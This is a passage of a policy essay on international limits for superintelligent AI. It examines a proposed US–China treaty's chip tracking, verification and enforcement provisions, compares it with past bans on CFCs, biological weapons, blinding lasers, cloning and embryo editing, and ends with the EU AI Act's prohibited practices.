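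They rejected voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also rejected tracking only new chips, because a developer with enough untracked old chips could still train a dangerous model, even if new chips soon outnumbered old ones.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would also give those countries a reason to join.

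To keep new methods and better chips from undermining these limits, the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to train outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

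Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for restricting AI research. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor them. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of normal progress. Finally, an entirely different approach to AI might need little computation from the start.

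To enforce the research rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. But a breakthrough might come from someone else. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and only eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach undetected.

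### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much land and electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would therefore also need sales records, police investigations and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

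A thousand chips are enough to exceed the treaty's limit. Using the same fast number format at half their rated speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁵ in four months, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. The treaty is therefore much better at preventing a secret project on the scale of recent frontier models than at preventing every breach of its limit.

Governments can easily lose track of AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. The Chinese government had little reason to help enforce those controls. It would help look for hidden chips under a treaty it wanted to keep, but it could also break the treaty by hiding chips itself.

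Informants might reveal violations that satellites miss. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting breaches, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. People working on a secret ASI project might be afraid of it, so Scher and colleagues think some would come forward if it were safe. They also considered paying informants, but worried that this would look like bribing people to betray their countries.

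A government could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and a maximum of 20 inspections per country each year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of members voted against it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, though that would require a larger council.

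The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence agencies. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other surveillance, or hide evidence from them. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That makes the agreement easier for generals to accept, but it also makes those sites the obvious place for a secret project.

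### Knowing what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed log of every training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the logs, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the weights matched.

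The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an illegal run and inspectors check n of them, the probability of missing all of those chips is about

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If one chip in a hundred took part, checking 300 chips gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if inspectors know where all the chips are and the owner cannot tamper with the recording.

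Current chips do not offer that security. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state that feared getting caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year, so they kept the estimate. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce new chips or modify old ones. Until that work is finished, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

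In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues also thought states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, though nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices needed. They described six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

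A simpler method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow cables hinder training but still allow finished models to run. Newer training methods are making this approach less reliable. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training in their tests with 500 times less communication. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model on computers spread over three continents.

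That model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²² operations. The draft would require approval for a run of that size. It would also forbid research on decentralised training, but people would still know the methods that researchers have already published.

The draft's inspectors would find it even harder to check what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much, so their draft concentrates on training. They warned that monitoring would become harder with each more capable generation and might become impossible. After the attack on Hugging Face, a treaty signed now would need stricter rules on use than the draft contains, or would have to require governments to switch off some existing models.

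### Would governments accept it?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also say it would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, cause losses for industry and investors, and risk leaking secrets during inspections. They think governments would accept these drawbacks if they understood the danger. This is plausible in the 30% column of the table above, where both sides want to stop if they can trust each other.

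But a government may prefer a race even if the other side offers to stop. Suppose American leaders think they have an 80% chance of winning. In the 10% column, they would still expect −24 from a race, because competition doubles the risk. If they think competition adds no risk, they would expect 23, which is better than the zero from a mutual halt. No inspection system could then persuade them to sign, because they would not want the deal.

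Trump's public remarks suggest that he thinks this way. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Advocates of a treaty would have to change Trump's estimate of the risk or wait for a president with a different one.

Competition over chips could make verification harder. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thinks Chinese manufacturers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors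 would have to watch a second supply chain, entirely inside one of the countries they most need to check. Verification would then be harder but still possible, because advanced chip factories are still large and few.

The draft also lets owners keep their chips, so a member country that openly broke the agreement could start training very quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay training by a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues judged that good inspections made this sacrifice unnecessary.

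A country could leave after a year's notice, but first it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build ASI would have no reason to comply. One alternative in the commentary is to fit American and Chinese data centres with switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make leaving much harder, but a false alarm or a hacker could destroy a large part of a country's computing capacity.

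### Would it lead to war?

If a country kept developing ASI, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft would then allow "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. In an emergency, a state could attack first. It could also attack a country that had never signed.

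Scher and colleagues argue that ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states that attacked a violator would be acting in self-defence. They prefer to state the threat of attack openly because a clear threat is more likely to deter a violation. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, use no more force than necessary, and not use the attack to take territory or replace a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

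The legal argument for using force to enforce a ban is weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is much further from an attack than that. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

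The practical objection is more serious. The countries most capable of building ASI have nuclear weapons, so a strike on one of their data centres could start a nuclear war. Leaders would know this and might not carry out the threat, in which case it would deter only weaker states. Those states might reasonably see the agreement as a way for two powers to control everyone else.

A government could also attack because of bad intelligence. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by unanimous agreement, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A member should at least lose its vote when the council judges that member's conduct.

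The rules on chips could add to the danger. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to disable. But a government that fears an attack will see this as a reason to hide some of its chips, which would give its rivals grounds for suspicion.

Supporters of the agreement can reply that an uncontrolled race could cause a war too. If one country seemed about to build a machine that would make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, the rivals might strike first. Inspections could prevent some of these crises by showing that no such project existed. This is a good argument for inspections and for a direct line between governments, but a weaker one for approving military strikes in advance, because governments could sign the agreement without that article and still use sanctions against a violator.

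### What governments have agreed so far

No government has agreed to the limits on training AI models that Scher and colleagues propose. The closest things are a few declarations, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a plan for governments to warn each other about incidents.

At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. In *Statement*, a response to that week's meetings, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the sentiment but asked for practical measures such as licensing and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

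Later that week, Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's one-page statement also mentioned the dialogue and the channel. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and neither side specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

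Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was a hope rather than a commitment, but an exchange would be useful groundwork for a treaty, because governments that use the same tests can at least agree on what a model can do.

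Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said both that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no statement released after the talks, so the leaders did not settle the question in writing.

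Even a clear version would only restrict how armed forces use AI, and both countries could go on training whatever models they liked. Xi did ask for more coordination to keep AI "always" under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. A ban on ASI would probably fail that test. The two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

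Scher and colleagues also sketched a gradual route to their agreement, which gives a rough measure of this progress. The two countries would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other in confidence about their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test the inspections only after that. The planned incident channel belongs to the second step, but Trump and Xi have not announced the promise on cyberattacks or any exchange of information about training runs.

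The UN and Barbados also held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in 2026. dpa-AFX reports that Guterres called on governments there to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". His call did not commit anyone to a ban or a limit.

In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate document, the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that countries should require companies to accept its principles before selling in their markets. Governments could impose that condition without waiting for the United States or China. The condition would not stop a company from building ASI for its own use, but losing access to a market as large as the European Union would leave it with less money to do so.

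## What past bans on technologies achieved

Macron's idea of tying market access to safety rules has a successful precedent. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, stopped its members from trading those chemicals with countries outside it, and every country eventually joined. The treaty against biological weapons has a much worse record. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then broke it on an enormous scale.

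Supporters of a ban on ASI cite past bans as proof that people can turn down a technology. Opponents reply that people have only turned down technologies they did not much want. To judge that reply, it helps to know what each ban forbade, who enforced it and what people gave up.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs over about a decade. They soon agreed to stop entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing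 countries, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

Under the Montreal Protocol, each government polices its own factories and reports how much of the controlled chemicals it produces and uses. A committee of member countries handles cases of non-compliance. The treaty relies heavily on funding from rich countries, which pay poorer ones to convert their factories. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, donors helped pay to close its plants. Production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 99%. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

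Some producers still broke the ban on CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The breach took about six years to notice, but because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, a few measuring stations could detect emissions from factories that no inspector had visited.

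The ban on CFCs was fairly cheap because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Those replacements existed partly because of the ban. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation, and resumed the search in 1986. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut in 2016.

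### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which was meant to prevent anyone from using disease as a weapon, opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 members. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax for vaccine work but not for weapons.

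The convention has no inspectors. Its members exchange only voluntary yearly declarations about their civilian work, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders decided to build a new generation of biological weapons sometime between 1969 and 1971, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). They seem to have already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when they signed it in 1972. Their scientists used genetic engineering to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. The work involved five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat, the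 supposedly civilian agency at its centre, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

Outsiders had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not prove they were lying. The full size of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Zilinskas writes that Russian officials later denied it again, and he thinks parts of the programme survive.

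The Soviet motives are a warning for any treaty on ASI. According to the historians quoted in Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet officials appear to have expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was secretly doing the same. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Zilinskas also describes a motive that inspections would have done less to address. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get money for it.

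The convention failed to stop the country that built the largest programme. It may have worked better elsewhere, since the United States did not resume making biological weapons, but without inspections nobody knows how many countries have complied. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Talks on verification continue, and after a session in August 2026 a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals on that and six other subjects, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

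Accusations of violations are also hard to settle. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence, but the convention gives the accused no standard procedure for disproving such a claim.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a mass scale, and that Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to mislead poorer countries into thinking they were useless. If so, the United States gave up a real military capability. But it kept its nuclear weapons, and it stood to lose if its enemies acquired a cheap alternative to them.

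### Weapons made to blind

In October 1995 governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to an existing convention on especially cruel weapons. It forbids armies to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and members to transfer them to anyone, but building them remains legal. Armies may also keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable enemy sensors, even if these occasionally blind someone.

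The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for the protocol, arguing that blinding a soldier for life causes far more suffering than is needed to stop him fighting. Governments acted before these weapons had become common. The US army was developing a rifle-mounted laser and cancelled it that same month. China had shown a portable model at an arms fair earlier in the year and reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

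The treaty banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and each member is responsible for its own forces. More than 100 states have joined, and nobody has documented an army using lasers to blind people on a large scale. American officials reportedly suspected North Korea, which has not joined, of pointing a Chinese-made laser at two helicopters in 2003.

Armies gave up very little when governments banned blinding laser weapons. A rifle stops a soldier just as well, and lasers that dazzle people temporarily remain legal. Generals also had reason to fear blinding lasers, which could end the career of an expensively trained pilot. Governments have found it much harder to agree on autonomous weapons, which they are discussing under the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

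### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people found the idea of cloning a person repugnant, and scientists warned that the method was unsafe. President Bill Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning within days. Britain made cloning a person a crime in 2001, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and dozens of other countries passed bans, but the US Congress never did. At the UN, governments tried to write a treaty. They all opposed cloning babies but disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research, and they settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

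There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, although many people thought the bans would fail. The political scientist David Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, describes how the magazine *Wired* presented human cloning as unstoppable between 1997 and 2002. A 2001 cover article predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. An executive whose company worked on cloning animals said it had probably happened already because it was "too bloody easy".

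Karpf thinks the predictions of human cloning failed because forecasters imagined a lone genius. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team that tried to clone a human would have to deceive its ethics board for years, and every member would risk becoming unemployable. Private investors were unlikely to fund the work, because they seldom pay for research this uncertain.

The bans are only partly responsible for the lack of human cloning, because cloning was already difficult. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two living babies. Anyone repeating this with humans would need many women willing to risk a miscarriage or a very sick child.

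Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Critics fear that a mistake could harm a child and later generations, and that parents might start choosing traits. In a 2020 survey of national rules, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. National health authorities, courts and hospital ethics committees enforce these rules.

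In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. He was fined 3 million yuan and spent about three years in custody. China then changed its criminal code to forbid implanting edited or cloned embryos.

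Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's project, and a journalist found the trial in a public Chinese register just before the announcement, but nobody had stopped it. Chinese investigators said that He had forged an ethics certificate, the sort of thing Karpf expected a university to prevent.

The twins gained little from the experiment. Their father had HIV, but clinics can already wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Editing might offer much more if it could safely reduce the risk of common diseases, and the ban would then be harder to maintain. An American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

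### ASI beside the five bans

| Forbidden thing | Benefit people gave up | Substitute | Who could make it | How easily others could see cheating | Would one violation be a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate | Yes, within a few years | Dozens of chemical companies | Easily, though not quickly | No, the damage depends on the amount |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for the few states that had them | Dozens of states, perhaps some terrorists | With great difficulty | Possibly, if the disease were contagious |
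| Blinding lasers | Small | Yes, ordinary weapons and dazzlers | Any state with a modern arms industry | Hard before use, easier once people are hurt | No |
| Human cloning | Small | Yes, for most people, other fertility treatments | A few specialised teams | Hard unless someone talks | No |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Usually, embryo screening | Many fertility clinics, with expert help | Hard unless someone talks | No, though the child's descendants could inherit a mistake |
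| ASI | Enormous if it works | Partly | A few companies today, probably more later | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to check | Quite possibly |

The benefit of ASI is the hardest entry to fill in because it depends on how risky developers believe ASI is, and they disagree. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that a machine likely to destroy its maker is worth nothing to its maker. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people building something they know to be useless. But a company that puts the risk at 1% sees an enormous potential gain, while one that puts it at 50% sees a danger to itself. None of the other five cases involved such a large possible gain or so much disagreement about whether it was a gain at all.

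Existing models and specialised tools like AlphaFold can provide part of what people want from ASI, such as faster progress in medicine and science. They would not satisfy a government that wants a decisive military advantage, or a company that wants to replace its staff. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses cleaning to illustrate the difference between helping workers and replacing them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

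Very few companies can train a frontier model, which makes ASI look more like CFCs than gene editing. Aguirre observes that the only known way to build powerful general AI takes so much computation that not building it is, in a sense, easy. That advantage will shrink as algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed.

Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than a weapons laboratory hidden in a vaccine factory. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the data centre's purpose would be harder to recognise than that of a half-built reactor. A training run also wouldn't release anything like CFC-11, which can be detected in the air from another continent.

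The last column matters most. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. Cutting CFC production by 99% therefore removed nearly all of the problem. A 99% success rate could be useless against a machine that endangers everyone if it is built once. Suppose that each of n developers has a probability v of secretly building one, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one does is

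1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

If each developer has a 1% chance of breaching the ban, the chance of at least one breach is about 5% with five developers and 63% with a hundred. The small number of AI companies is therefore a much bigger advantage than the small number of producers was for the ozone treaty, and it is more urgent to keep that number from growing. This reasoning depends on the first ASI being uncontrollable. If it were dangerous but people could shut it down, a ban with a few breaches would still do a lot of good.

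### Have people ever refused something valuable?

Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, argues that slowing down a technology is common. She lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning among the technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. One of her strongest examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

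She also thinks the economic pressure behind inventions is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The case is good evidence that a valuable invention can sit unused, but it tells us little about bans, because nobody was trying to stop penicillin, and once wartime governments wanted it, factories mass-produced it within a few years.

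AI Impacts has looked for better evidence through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of these cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for each.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
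|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Protests, accidents and political decisions |
| Challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | Ethics boards, which get the blame if a volunteer dies |

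These sums are far larger than anything given up by banning blinding lasers. AI Impacts compared them with AI funding of about $100 billion a year, though that figure dates from 2023 and spending has since grown several times over. The study's explanation is that regulators lean heavily towards refusing because they get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on use can also hold back development. For example, American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper around 1970, partly because companies built too few to learn from.

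It is doubtful that this would happen with AI. A company could keep improving a dangerous system in its own laboratory without selling it. And the norms that stopped geoengineering took hold when few scientists' careers depended on it, whereas many scientists' careers already depend on AI.

A bigger weakness, which AI Impacts admits, is that it is unclear who could have collected the value in these cases. Someone could have collected some of it, since switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. But Pfizer might not have earned much more from earlier Covid vaccines, even though they would have saved many lives. Grace's strep A example has the same problem, since most of the deaths are in poor countries, where drug companies make little money. AI Impacts expects a company to find it easier to keep the profits from AI than from nuclear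 power or geoengineering. Its researchers also looked specifically for technologies that people resisted, so their list cannot show how often resistance fails.

Barnett and colleagues make the opposite case, arguing that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. For example, two men independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and two filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. They argue that a ban can succeed when a substitute works about as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear energy, but fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. They have an interest in this conclusion because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

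Simultaneous inventions such as the telephone show that no single inventor is indispensable, so persuading one company to stop developing dangerous AI will not be enough. They are not evidence that a legal ban would fail, because no government had forbidden the telephone.

The failed bans in the essay are better evidence, but most of them were meant to keep a technology from others rather than to end its use. In the early 19th century, Britain forbade the export of industrial machinery that its own factories used every day, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading while its own agencies relied on it. Encryption is still a worrying precedent for AI in one respect, because software that anyone can copy is very hard to recall.

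Nuclear weapons are a harder case for supporters of a ban. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working, and tested its own bomb three years later. One lesson researchers have drawn, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. To support restricting AI research, Scher and colleagues cite a more hopeful precedent from the same year, the US Atomic Energy Act, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. The Act shows that such a law is possible, but Soviet spies had already obtained the design of an American bomb, so it doesn't show that such a law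 works.

The history of nuclear weapons also fits poorly with the claim of inevitability. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, although many more could build one, and South Africa dismantled its six. Some of the countries that refrained had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which partly substitutes for having the bomb. Still, for half a century many governments have gone without the most powerful weapon ever made. Although the world has survived with nine nuclear powers, similar restraint may not be enough for ASI, because one uncontrolled system might be enough to destroy the world.

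Human cloning is the exception Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. They argue that a cloned child would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation without cloning proves little. This is convincing, and Karpf partly agrees. He writes that the arguments for making cloned people were never compelling, and asks whether anyone regrets their absence. If nobody does, cloning shows that confident predictions can be wrong, but it is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine worth trillions of dollars.

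The reply that successful bans gave up little is therefore mostly right about the five cases in the table. The largest sacrifice was probably giving up CFCs, and companies found replacements. States that badly wanted a banned technology cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. No ban in the record has held for long when the banned technology offered a large, quick gain that one owner could easily keep and that was impossible to get another way.

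However, this judgment partly reflects hindsight, because people tend to underestimate the value of a technology that never arrived. In the 1980s, chemical companies insisted that CFCs would be very hard to replace. If governments had believed them and done nothing, CFCs might now be considered too useful to ban.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology and may drive it underground or abroad. Some CFC-11 production did go underground after it was banned, but the illegal factories made a small fraction of what the legal ones once had. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago defends a more modest aim than stopping technology altogether. He thinks people can still influence which technologies arrive first, so that safer ones arrive before dangerous ones.

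Barnett and colleagues, who oppose bans, accept that they can cause delay. They mean it as a criticism when they say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", but delay is the purpose of a moratorium. In an earlier paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), two of them, Erdil and Besiroglu, thought governments could enforce limits on very large training runs for some time, but saw no good reason to be confident that they could do so for several decades. They also noted that hardly any past technology could have raised economic output tenfold, so history offers few close comparisons.

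A delay can also end suddenly. Scientists avoided research on geoengineering for about 30 years after the idea was first proposed. In 2006, the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and according to AI Impacts, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

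## Limiting what permitted machines may do

Restricting how a machine is used preserves its useful applications and avoids the hardest part of past technology bans, which was withholding something people badly wanted.

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the most detailed law of this kind. It forbids a few practices, sets conditions for others and leaves most AI alone.

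### What the European Union forbids

Article 5 of the Act, reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, has forbidden eight practices since 2 February 2025. These include offering or using a system that manipulates people through hidden or deceptive techniques, or one that exploits their age, disability or poverty, if the system is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also forbids social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in unrelated matters, and predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime.

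The remaining four mostly concern faces and bodies. The Act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids inferring the emotions of workers and students, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data may not be used to guess someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with some exceptions.

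For seven of the eight practices the EU AI Act prohibits, it is an offence to place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. For the eighth, live facial recognition by the police, only use is an offence. Building the system is legal in every case. The Act does not apply to models that developers use for research or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A university could therefore train a program to read emotions from faces and publish a paper on how well it works, but an employer who used the same program on staff would break the law.

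The rule on live facial recognition shows how precisely a use restriction can separate permitted uses of a machine from forbidden ones. Police with cameras in a railway station may search the crowd for a missing child or a suspected terrorist, but not for a shoplifter. They need approval beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected. Each country also decides whether to allow these searches. A ban on building the system could not make these distinctions, because the cameras and software are the same in every case.

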